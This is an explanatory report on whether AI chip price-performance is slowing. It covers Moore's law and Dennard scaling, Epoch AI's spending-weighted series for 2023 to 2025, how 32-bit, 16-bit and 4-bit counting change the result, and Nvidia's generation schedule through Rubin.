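# Slowing hardware improvement in AI chips: the evidence, the causes and what a plateau would mean

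## What do Moore's law and price-performance mean for AI chips?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most well-known ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. For decades, each new generation of chips gave more computing power for the same money, and forecasts of AI progress often assume this will continue.

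That assumption rests on two ideas that people often confuse. Moore's law is about how many transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, a manufacturer can cheaply fit on one chip. Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. The two moved together for much of the twentieth century, so confusing them did little harm.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made his prediction about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and the like) a manufacturer should put on one piece of silicon to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more widely, but adding too many lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was 50 components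 in 1965 and thought that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected a component in 1970 to cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, Moore drew his line through only five points. The trend held, and ten years later he analyzed what had caused the growth. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) started from a growth in complexity of about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly better packing that left less of the surface unused. He thought such cleverness could add another factor of four at most, so he forecast that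 the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is the version most people now mean by Moore's law.

Neither version of Moore's law describes how fast a chip runs or what a customer pays for it. But as the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) notes, people had come to associate the term with the broader expectation that computers will keep getting faster. That expectation was reasonable for about thirty years, for a reason explained by research other than Moore's.

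### Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel chips

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) described how to shrink a transistor using a single scaling factor, κ, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Their method divides all the lengths and the voltage by κ, and multiplies the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts by κ. The current then falls by a factor of κ too. Since power is voltage times current, each circuit draws 1/κ² as much power as before. It also takes up 1/κ² as much area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Each circuit also switches κ times faster.

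A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, which the industry names after a nominal size such as 3 nanometres. With κ at about 1.4, a new node gave manufacturers twice as many transistors in the same area, each of them 1.4 times faster, and the chip ran no hotter.

Dennard and colleagues had already found the flaw in it. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through it even below that threshold. How sharply this leakage falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so it does not scale down with the rest of the transistor. In 1974, when transistors were large, leakage was mainly a problem for memory chips, but three decades later it had become the main problem in chip design. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained why in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). Leakage grows exponentially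 as the threshold falls, so designers could no longer lower the threshold, and lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes the chip slower. The supply voltage had hardly fallen since the 130-nanometre node.

Under Dennard's rules, if transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4 and run 1.4 times faster, as before, but the voltage stays fixed, each one draws as much power as its larger predecessor. Twice as many fit in every square millimetre, so heat per unit of area doubles with each step. To avoid this, manufacturers stopped raising the clock rate, a change the National Research Council committee dates to around 2004. Before then, the performance of a single processor, which the committee measured mainly by clock rate, grew about 100-fold per decade; afterwards it grew about twofold per decade. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*,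 go by power per unit of area and date the end of Dennard scaling a little later, saying that it slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012.

Transistors kept shrinking, so designers had more of them every few years. They could not run them faster, so they built more processing units and ran them in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues point out that this also saves energy. Power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage. If halving a unit's clock rate allows a 30% lower voltage, the unit draws 0.5 × 0.7², or about a quarter, of its original power. Two of these slower units do the same work as the fast one for about half the power.

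Adding processors only helps if the work can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, the whole program can't run more than ten times faster, however many processors it uses. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Much ordinary software is hard to divide, but graphics is well suited to it because a chip can compute thousands of pixels at the same time. GPUs were developed for that job and turned out to suit neural networks too.

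### What an accelerator does

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep-learning model as little more than a lot of matrix multiplications. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, the chip multiplies each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the products to get one entry of the result. It repeats this for every pairing of a row with a column. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids produces a million entries, each requiring about a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions, so the total is roughly two billion floating-point operations (FLOP). No entry depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at once.

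The arithmetic units take up much of the chip. Hennessy and Patterson describe a simple example, Google's first TPU, which has been in use since 2015. It has a grid of 256 by 256 units that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Together, they do about 100 times as many operations per cycle as a single core of a general-purpose processor can sustain. The grid takes up 29% of the chip, and the control circuits, which are large in an ordinary processor, take up about 2%. Nvidia splits its arithmetic among separate cores, with 132 in the H100 and 148 in the newer B200, according to *How to Think About GPUs* in How To Scale Your Model.

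A further 29% of that first TPU is on-chip memory, because fetching numbers takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on them. According to Hennessy and Patterson, reading a block from even a small on-chip memory takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit whole numbers, and reading from off-chip memory takes much more still. In the example above, two million input numbers feed two billion operations, so each number is used a thousand times. If the chip keeps a number in on-chip memory, it only has to fetch it from off the chip once.

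No current model fits in on-chip memory, so most of a model's numbers sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Large models don't fit in the HBM of one accelerator either, so their developers connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and the links between them can slow down the rest of the machine. How long a computation takes on any one chip depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, how fast it can move data and how much data it can hold. If a task is limited by the speed of memory, doubling the chip's arithmetic speed won't make it run faster.

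A chip's speed also depends on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Scientific computing commonly uses 64 or 32 bits. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, and Hennessy and Patterson report that by 2019, 16 bits often sufficed for training a model, while running a trained one regularly used 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need smaller arithmetic units and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip can do more operations per second on them, though each operation is less exact. A chip maker that quotes 8-bit speed for a new chip and 16-bit speed for the old one can therefore report a doubling without having improved the hardware. To compare speeds across formats, analysts multiply operations per second by the bits per number and call the result bit-operations per second.

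### Price-performance and how to read its growth

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a chip provides per dollar of its price, adjusted for inflation. For example, a hypothetical chip that costs $25,000 and does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second provides 40 billion operations per second per dollar. Multiplying by 16 bits gives 640 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. If the same chip does 8-bit operations at twice the rate, it provides 80 billion operations per second per dollar, but still 640 billion bit-operations.

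For the market as a whole, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides it by all the money spent on them:

price-performance = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

A cheap, excellent chip barely moves this average if hardly anybody buys it. The average uses the theoretical peak performance from the maker's specifications, and real programs fall short of that peak by amounts that depend on the software, memory and links. It also leaves out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) likewise covers the purchase price but not electricity, cooling or buildings. Total cost of ownership includes these costs, and a chip that improves on one measure may improve less on the other.

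Researchers usually report growth in price-performance as a doubling time. If it takes *T* years to double, the growth per year is

2^(1/*T*) − 1

because the yearly factor, multiplied by itself *T* times, has to come to two. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The yearly factor is 2^(1/2.46), or about 1.33, so price-performance grew by about 33% a year. For chips sold from 2023 to 2025 Epoch AI arrived at 1.7 years, which the formula turns into 50% (the institute's own figure, before rounding, is 49%).

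Compounded over ten years, the slower rate gives about 17 times as much computing per dollar, and the faster one about 59 times. This difference doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because the older study counts 32-bit operations and weights every GPU model equally, while the newer one counts bit-operations and gives most weight to the best-selling chips.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has claimed a 25-fold improvement in GPUs every five years. That is about 90% a year, compared with about 41% for a doubling every two years. This claim, known as Huang's law, covers chip performance but not price. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive counts as a doubling under Huang's law, although its price-performance is unchanged.

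In this report, a slowdown means that price-performance is growing more slowly than its earlier trend. A plateau means that growth stays near zero for at least one full generation. A generation is a new chip architecture, not a refresh, which is an improved version of an existing one. A fall in growth from 50% a year to 33% would be a slowdown, but buyers would still get about 17 times as much performance per dollar after a decade.

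### Three meanings of "Moore's law is over"

People who say Moore's law is dead may mean that density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is growing more slowly. There is good evidence that it is. Hennessy and Patterson compared Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 forecast and found that they began to lag around 2000 and were about 15-fold behind by 2018. If the gap opened evenly over those years, density doubled about every three and a half years instead of every two. The National Research Council committee saw no such lag in 2011, but it counted transistors per chip, which can also increase when chips get bigger.

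Others mean that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, which is closer to what Moore wrote about in 1965. Testing this claim requires data on manufacturing costs and yields as well as density, because the number of transistors per dollar is the number per square millimetre divided by the cost per square millimetre. If a new node doubles both the density and the cost per square millimetre, Moore's law still holds in the popular sense, but a transistor costs the same as before.

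The claim that matters most for AI is that accelerators no longer give more for the money. It is the furthest from Moore, as a simple breakdown shows:

operations per second per dollar of price = (operations per second per transistor) × (transistors per dollar of production cost) × (production cost ÷ price)

Price-performance can be split into performance per transistor, transistors per dollar of production cost, and production cost as a share of price. Moore's law mainly affects the second. The first depends on design, including how much of the chip does arithmetic, how fast it runs and how many bits it uses for each number. The third depends on the seller's margin. If engineers got twice the work out of each transistor, price-performance would double even if transistors stayed at the same cost for a whole generation. Testing whether price-performance is levelling off therefore requires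 the measured performance and actual prices of accelerators, and the prices have to be interpreted with the margin in mind. A seller without serious rivals can keep the whole benefit of cheaper production, and buyers would then see a plateau while the engineering was still improving.

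## Has the computing power a dollar buys stopped growing as fast?

The answer depends on which operations one counts. In bit-operations, the computing power a dollar buys grew faster from 2023 to 2025 than in the previous fifteen years. In 16-bit operations, it grew about as fast as before. In 32-bit operations, which most of the older studies count, the Nvidia chips that dominated sales at the end of 2025 provide less computing power per dollar than the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. All three results come from the same chips at the same prices, so people who agree on the data can still disagree about whether growth has slowed.

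### The trend before 2023

The most thorough estimate of the earlier rate comes from Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Epoch merged two existing lists of GPUs and dropped all models from before 2006, partly because it could not check their speeds against the makers' data sheets. It then fitted an exponential trend to the number of 32-bit operations per second that a dollar bought. That number grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years).

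The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of GPUs more than that narrow interval suggests. It was 2.07 years (40% a year) for the 26 models in the data that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years (26% a year) for the 57 models that were the best value on the market in some month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster figure had more to do with budgets than engineering. If AI labs spent more on top GPUs over time, the GPUs they used would improve faster than GPUs in general. The machine learning sample was also small, and its interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years includes the general trend. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years for the whole period.

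Number format seemed to make little difference at the time. For the 91 GPUs with a known 16-bit speed, price-performance at 16 bits doubled every 2.3 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 32-bit trend. An earlier analysis by Bergal (2019) had found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits and every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but the 1.8-year figure was based on nine data points.

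Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators that researchers had used in notable AI experiments since 2010. Among the 33 with price-performance figures, 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Where a chip had no clear release price, as with Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated one from Google Cloud's rental price, assuming a 40% profit margin. It also warned that comparing chips on 32-bit performance is biased against AI chips. The best value on its list was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming graphics card.

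Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, looked at leading data-centre GPUs and used a different kind of price. Epoch AI explains that the price per GPU is one-eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server, adjusted for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices.

These estimates range from 26% to 40% a year, so growth would have to fall below 26% before one could confidently call it a slowdown.

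### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's current series covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Its formula, total performance divided by total spending, can also be written as an average of the individual chips' price-performance, with each chip weighted by its share of spending:

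price-performance = Σ (share of the quarter's spending on chip *i*) × (performance per dollar of chip *i*)

Epoch AI gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. In the last quarter of 2025, the figure was 1.76 for the GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and 2.33 for its refresh, the GB300. It was 4.38 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e. Buyers spent 53% of their money on the GB300, 26% on the GB200 and only 3% on the TPU v6e, and the average weighted by spending was 2.32. The TPU v6e was the best value on the list, but leaving it out would lower the average only to 2.23.

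The same sum for other quarters gives the following values:

| Quarter | Average purchase (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to all twelve quarters and found that price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over.

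The average stayed flat because the H100 offered only a little more computing power per dollar than its predecessor, the A100, and a weaker chip then pulled the average down. The H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the A100 does 310 trillion, so the H100 is 3.2 times as fast. But Epoch AI puts the H100's 2023 price at $30,000, and its sales data put the A100's at about $12,000. The H100 therefore cost 2.5 times as much and gave buyers about 27% more speed per dollar. It already accounted for almost half of all spending in early 2023, so the average included part of that gain from the start. Nvidia then began to sell the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market with a value of only 0.31, which took 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024.

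The series flattened again at the end, with the average rising only 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell. A flat year in this series is weak evidence of a plateau, since the series should flatten between any two chip generations, however good the next one is.

The uncertainty around the 49% estimate is also probably wider than its interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance went from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar in two and three-quarter years, which is about 40% a year from end to end. The fitted line is steeper because most of the growth falls between a long flat stretch at the start and a short one at the end. Epoch AI calculated the interval by resampling the data, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices, and the three years include only one complete change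 of generation, from the H100 to Blackwell.

Some of the growth did not come from new hardware. The H100's own figure rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the period because Epoch AI assumes its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and because inflation reduced the value of the dollar.

### Why the old and new figures are not like for like

The 49% and the older 33% differ in what they count, whose prices they use and which chips they include.

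The older figure covers only 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the circuits that work on shorter numbers, where accelerators have gained most of their speed. On average, the chips in the 2023 study ran about 8 times as fast at 16 bits, using units built for matrix multiplication, as at 32 bits. A gain that large would take about seven years at the usual pace of 32-bit progress. Epoch AI estimated elsewhere that GPUs' raw operations per second had grown by only around 20% a year, with matrix units and shorter formats adding further gains. Our World in Data still plots the 32-bit measure, for GPUs that were used to train models with over a billion parameters or were designed for machine learning. It warns that modern training usually runs at lower precision, so real performance may be higher than its chart shows.

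The older studies mostly used release prices. Nvidia no longer publishes list prices for its flagship chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates what buyers paid from news reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by executives. The H100's price is the best documented. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of that generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Prices for newer chips are less certain. Estimates for the GB200 ran from $30,000 to $49,000, depending on how much of the surrounding rack they included. Epoch AI chose a range of $33,000 to $42,000 and called its method for choosing it "somewhat unprincipled". For the GB300, it added 10% to 20% to the GB200's price, which gives $38,000 to $49,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a programming error, since corrected, that had made Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025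 too high in its sales model.

These are chip prices, whereas Rahman divided up the price of a whole server. The difference matters for Blackwell, which Nvidia mostly sells in racks of 72 GPUs that include a lot of networking. Epoch AI cites estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis of $190,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server in 2025 and about $3.2 million, at the lower end, for a GB200 rack. That works out to $23,750 per GPU for the H100 and about $44,400 for the GB200. At those prices the GB200 gives about 1.35 times as much 16-bit performance per dollar as the H100, rather than 1.76 times. This comparison counts only operations, so it leaves out the faster links between GPUs in a rack than between separate servers.

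The new series also measures the average purchase, weighted by spending, rather than the best chip. A shift in what people buy can therefore change the figure even when the chips themselves stay the same, as happened with the H20.

The figures for Google's and Amazon's chips are also not directly comparable with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's table of data-sheet speeds lists the TPU v6e at 920 trillion 16-bit operations per second, no faster than an H100. The TPU v6e scores 5.88 because Epoch AI puts its cost at about $4,100, which is what Google pays its manufacturing partner, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI acknowledges that an outside customer would probably pay Google more than cost, so the score doesn't measure how much better Google's engineers are.

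### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison avoids some of these problems, because it uses bit-operations at both ends. Nvidia released the P100 in 2016. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Spread over nine years, that is

37^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 49% a year

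This matches the rate for 2023 to 2025 exactly, though the match is partly luck, in part because it depends on the starting point. In Epoch AI's data-sheet figures, 16-bit speed rose more than sixfold between the P100 and the V100 a year later, when Nvidia added its first matrix units. The remaining gain, about 21-fold in eight years, is roughly 46% a year before accounting for higher prices.

The result also depends on measuring each chip in its best number format. At 16 bits, the GB300 does 2,500 trillion operations per second and the P100 does 19 trillion. The GB300 is 132 times as fast and, after the price increase, gives 24 times the performance per dollar, a gain of 42% a year over nine years. At 32 bits, it is only 8.6 times as fast and gives 56% more performance per dollar, or 5% a year.

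### The GB300 against the H100 at 16 bits

The same check on the newest pair of chips matters more for the question of a slowdown. Epoch AI lists 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 and 2,500 trillion for the GB300. The middle of the GB300's price range is about $43,200 (the geometric mean of $38,000 and $49,000), and the H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. So

(2,500 ÷ 990) ÷ (43,200 ÷ 26,000) = 2.53 ÷ 1.66 ≈ 1.52

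At 16 bits the GB300 provides 1.52 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100, not 2.33 times. Uncertainty about the GB300's price can't close that gap, since the ratio is 1.73 at $38,000 and 1.34 at $49,000. The 1.52 and 2.33 figures are calculated with the same price, so the difference between them comes entirely from the speed.

The missing factor of 1.5 must come from a shorter number format, most likely 4 bits. For most chips, including the H100, the format doesn't affect bit-operations, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B200, which is the Blackwell chip without the processor that Nvidia pairs with it in the GB200. That is about four times its 16-bit speed, as expected. The GB300 is an exception, because its 16-bit speed is the same as the GB200's but its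 score in Epoch AI's series implies 50% more bit-operations.

The GB200 scores 1.76 at 16 bits, the same as in the published series. The refresh therefore gave people who train models at 16 bits less arithmetic per dollar than the chip it replaced, though its higher price bought about 100 gigabytes more memory per GPU.

The next table compares the results of each counting method for the same chips and prices. The last row counts every operation once, no matter how few bits its numbers use.

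| What one counts, per dollar | P100 to GB300, growth per year | GB200 (H100 = 1) | GB300 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 5% | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 16-bit operations | 42% | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Bit-operations in the best format | 49% | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Operations in the fastest format | 74% | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Analysts who want to stress Blackwell's lead tend to cite its 4-bit speed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared these chips for the debate on export controls and called Blackwell substantially more powerful than the H100's generation "when considering FP4 performance" (FP4 is a 4-bit format). That comparison is fair for a company that runs finished models at 4 bits, but not for one that trains at 16 bits. Bit-operations are a compromise between the two and may not match anyone's actual workload.

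### What a count of operations leaves out

All these figures use peak arithmetic speed, so they miss other improvements that make a chip more useful. The H200, Nvidia's refresh of the H100, has the same 16-bit speed, but its memory holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80 and moves 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI combines the two chips into one line and uses the H100's specifications for both. Buyers who moved to the H200 in 2024 got 43% more memory bandwidth, but this gain does not appear in the price-performance series.

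Over the longer run, leaving out memory had the opposite effect. In the 2023 study, memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, so the older trend overstated the gain for any task limited by memory.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference (running trained models) on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI reports on its *AI chips* page that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. These figures are not per dollar, but because the same chips supply both kinds of capacity, agent capacity per dollar grew by a factor about 1.8 times as large as operations per dollar did. If that holds up over more than one year, operations per dollar will have understated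 recent progress for companies that run models, whatever the measure shows about training.

### Which claims of a slowdown hold up

Measured in bit-operations per dollar, growth has not slowed since 2023. The end-to-end rate of 40% is at the top of the older range, and even the bottom of its 90% interval, 36%, is above the 33% that Epoch AI found for GPUs in general. Buyers saw almost no improvement for about six quarters, until Blackwell arrived.

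At 16 bits growth is weaker, but there is still no slowdown over the three years as a whole. Using the GB300's 16-bit value in every quarter, and leaving the other chips unchanged, lowers the average purchase at the end of 2025 from 2.32 to 1.89. Growth since early 2023 is then 30% a year from end to end, or about 40% with a fitted trend like Epoch AI's. Both are within the older range. Progress did stop within 2025, however. On this measure the average was practically the same in the last two quarters, because the GB300 was taking sales from a chip that was slightly better value.

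Comparing new servers at their early prices gives a hint of slowing. Nvidia listed an eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $34,000 per GPU for an H100 server in 2023. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast, so a dollar bought 2.3 times as much 16-bit performance. The same calculation gives 1.9 times for the step from that H100 server to the GB200 rack. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, and adjusting would raise the first more than the second. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two steps, the time between the A100 and the H100 was a little longer, and the rack contains equipment that the older servers lacked.

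Growth in chip speed has not slowed. From the H100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold in just under three years, or 37% a year. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, had found 36% a year for AI hardware in general. Where 16-bit price-performance has grown more slowly than speed, it is because prices rose. A higher price can mean either that the chip costs more to make or that the seller keeps more of the gain.

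The claim of a slowdown holds without qualification at 32 bits, where the GB300 provides 28% less computing power per dollar than the H100. This matters to people who run scientific simulations on these chips. For AI, it mostly shows that designers have stopped devoting chip area to arithmetic that AI developers no longer want, so a forecaster who extends a 32-bit trend to predict AI progress will be too pessimistic.

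None of these figures includes Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 49% a year since 2023, but the series behind it ends with 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete. The mix of chips has since changed. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. If the institute keeps pricing TPUs near cost, the change in mix alone could raise the average, and that increase would be weak evidence of whether Rubin is better value than Blackwell. Comparing the two requires Rubin's actual selling price and its speed at 16 bits as well as at 4.

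## How often do new generations of AI chips arrive, and on time?

Nvidia has released a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years for a decade. Rubin reached customers in the second half of 2026, as Nvidia had promised and a little under two years after Blackwell. Nvidia now works to a yearly schedule by selling a refresh between generations. The next refresh, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027 and may be much weaker than the product Nvidia first showed.

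### The release record

*Für Vera Rubin*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, dates Nvidia's generations to 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The table below adds recent refreshes and chips Nvidia has announced but not yet shipped. The announcement date is when Nvidia first named the chip publicly. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes all of these chips.

| Chip | Type | Announced | First volume shipments | TSMC process |
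|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | Generation | April 2016 | Mid-2016 | 16 nm |
| V100 | Generation | May 2017 | Second half of 2017 | 12 nm |
| A100 | Generation | May 2020 | Mid-2020 | 7 nm |
| H100 | Generation | March 2022 | Late 2022 | 4N |
| H200 | Refresh | November 2023 | Mid-2024 | 4N |
| B200 and GB200 (Blackwell) | Generation | March 2024 | Late 2024 | 4NP |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Refresh | March 2025 | Mid-2025 | 4NP |
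| Rubin | Generation | June 2024 | August 2026 | 3 nm |
| Rubin Ultra | Refresh | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | 3 nm |
| Feynman | Generation | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | A16 |

New generations have arrived every two years on average, with gaps of one, three, two, two and two years by year of release. Measured between first shipments, the last three gaps are nearly two and a half years (A100 to H100), a little over two (H100 to Blackwell) and about one and three-quarters (Blackwell to Rubin). Generations are not arriving more slowly, and may be arriving slightly faster.

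Announcement dates would give a distorted picture because the wait between announcement and shipping varies. The A100 was already shipping when Nvidia announced it, while the H100 took about half a year to follow its announcement. Nvidia first spoke of Rubin at the Computex trade show in 2024 and began volume shipments more than two years later, in August 2026, according to *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs.

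Nvidia releases new GPU generations more often than it moves to a new process node. The V100's 12 nm process was an improved version of the P100's 16 nm process, which may help explain why the V100 arrived only a year later. Blackwell's process, which ServerMO's *NVIDIA Rubin Architecture Deep Dive* lists as 4NP, also refines the one TSMC used for the H100. Rubin is therefore Nvidia's first data-centre GPU on a new node in four years.

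Nvidia's rivals have sped up too. Google released seven generations of TPU between 2015 and 2025, an average gap of 1.7 years, with the last three about a year apart. AMD released the Instinct MI250X in 2021 and the MI300X two years later, followed by a refresh in 2024 and a new architecture in 2025. Amazon made Trainium2 available to customers about two years after the first Trainium, and Trainium3 one year after that.

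### Why a generation takes years

Engineers start a new chip by choosing its architecture, which sets how much of the area goes to arithmetic, memory and links, and they test the design in simulation. When the layout is finished, they send it to the manufacturer, a step known as tape-out. The manufacturer uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that print the circuits onto silicon, and the first wafers take months to come back. If those chips have a fault, or too few of them work, the designers change the masks and wait again. Nvidia had to change Blackwell's masks in 2024 to improve its yield, the share of chips that work. Moving to a new manufacturing process, or node, adds work because the rules for drawing circuits change and early yields tend to be low.

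The memory has to be ready at the same time as the chip. HBM makers must show that their stacks run reliably at the speed the chip designer wants, a process called qualification. For Rubin, Nvidia asked for speeds well above the official standard to catch up with AMD, according to SemiAnalysis. The three memory makers struggled to reach those speeds, and SemiAnalysis believed that Micron had effectively no chance of supplying Rubin's memory.

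Nvidia sells most of its newest chips assembled in racks of 72, so its engineers must also design the trays, the liquid cooling and the copper connections between GPUs. Those connections caused many reliability problems when Nvidia began shipping the GB200 rack.

Software comes last and can take as long as the hardware fixes. Programmers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as possible. Kernels for Hopper, the H100's generation, don't run on Blackwell. Engineers had to rewrite them from scratch, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026).

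A company can release chips more often than the development time of each one suggests, because it works on several at once. If a chip takes four years from first design to shipment and the company starts one every two years, it also ships one every two years. Nvidia, for example, named its Feynman generation in 2025, when the earlier Rubin generation was still more than a year from the market.

The overlap doesn't make any single chip less likely to be late. A rack needs its silicon, memory, packaging, cooling, connections and software all to be ready. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance of all six being on time would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. This hypothetical example shows why a schedule is harder to keep when the product is a whole rack rather than a single chip.

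### From two years to one

Nvidia can keep a yearly schedule because a refresh skips most of these steps. The H200 and the GB300 kept the architecture of the chips they improved on, and Nvidia planned to put more Rubin dies (individual pieces of silicon) in each Rubin Ultra package. A refresh lets programmers keep their kernels and TSMC keep its manufacturing process.

Makers of circuit boards, memory and optical parts now go through a major change of materials about every year and a half, compared with about every three years before, according to *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn. The article gives much of the credit to Jensen Huang, who dealt directly with Nvidia's middle managers and pushed suppliers to adopt new materials before he left the company in November 2026.

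Ibarra and colleagues call Rubin a "Blackwell kicker", meaning a boosted version of Blackwell, because its internal design has changed relatively little. Nvidia's version numbers fit that view, with Blackwell at 100, Rubin at 107 and Feynman at 140. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so customers can start using it quickly and tune their software later. Feynman is a completely new family, and programmers will have to rewrite many of their kernels for it.

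If we count only the architectures that forced such a rewrite, Nvidia's recent dates are 2022 (Hopper), 2024 (Blackwell) and 2028 (Feynman), so the gap has doubled from two years to four. This is the best argument that Nvidia's generations are slowing, but it concerns design effort, not performance. Rubin has a new node and a new kind of memory, and its gains are large. Nvidia gives its 16-bit speed as 4,000 trillion operations per second, 1.6 times that of the GB300. It therefore makes sense to count Rubin as a generation when measuring performance, even though Nvidia took on less risk to build it.

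### Rubin arrived on time, with slower memory than promised

In March 2026 Nvidia announced that the chips in the Rubin platform were in full production but would not ship until the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, 2026). By June there were doubts about the schedule, but suppliers dismissed them and said they expected an upswing from the third quarter (Lee, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, 2026).

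Nvidia's accounts support what the suppliers said. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, its first of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang left, called this the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history. She also said that the largest cloud companies got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

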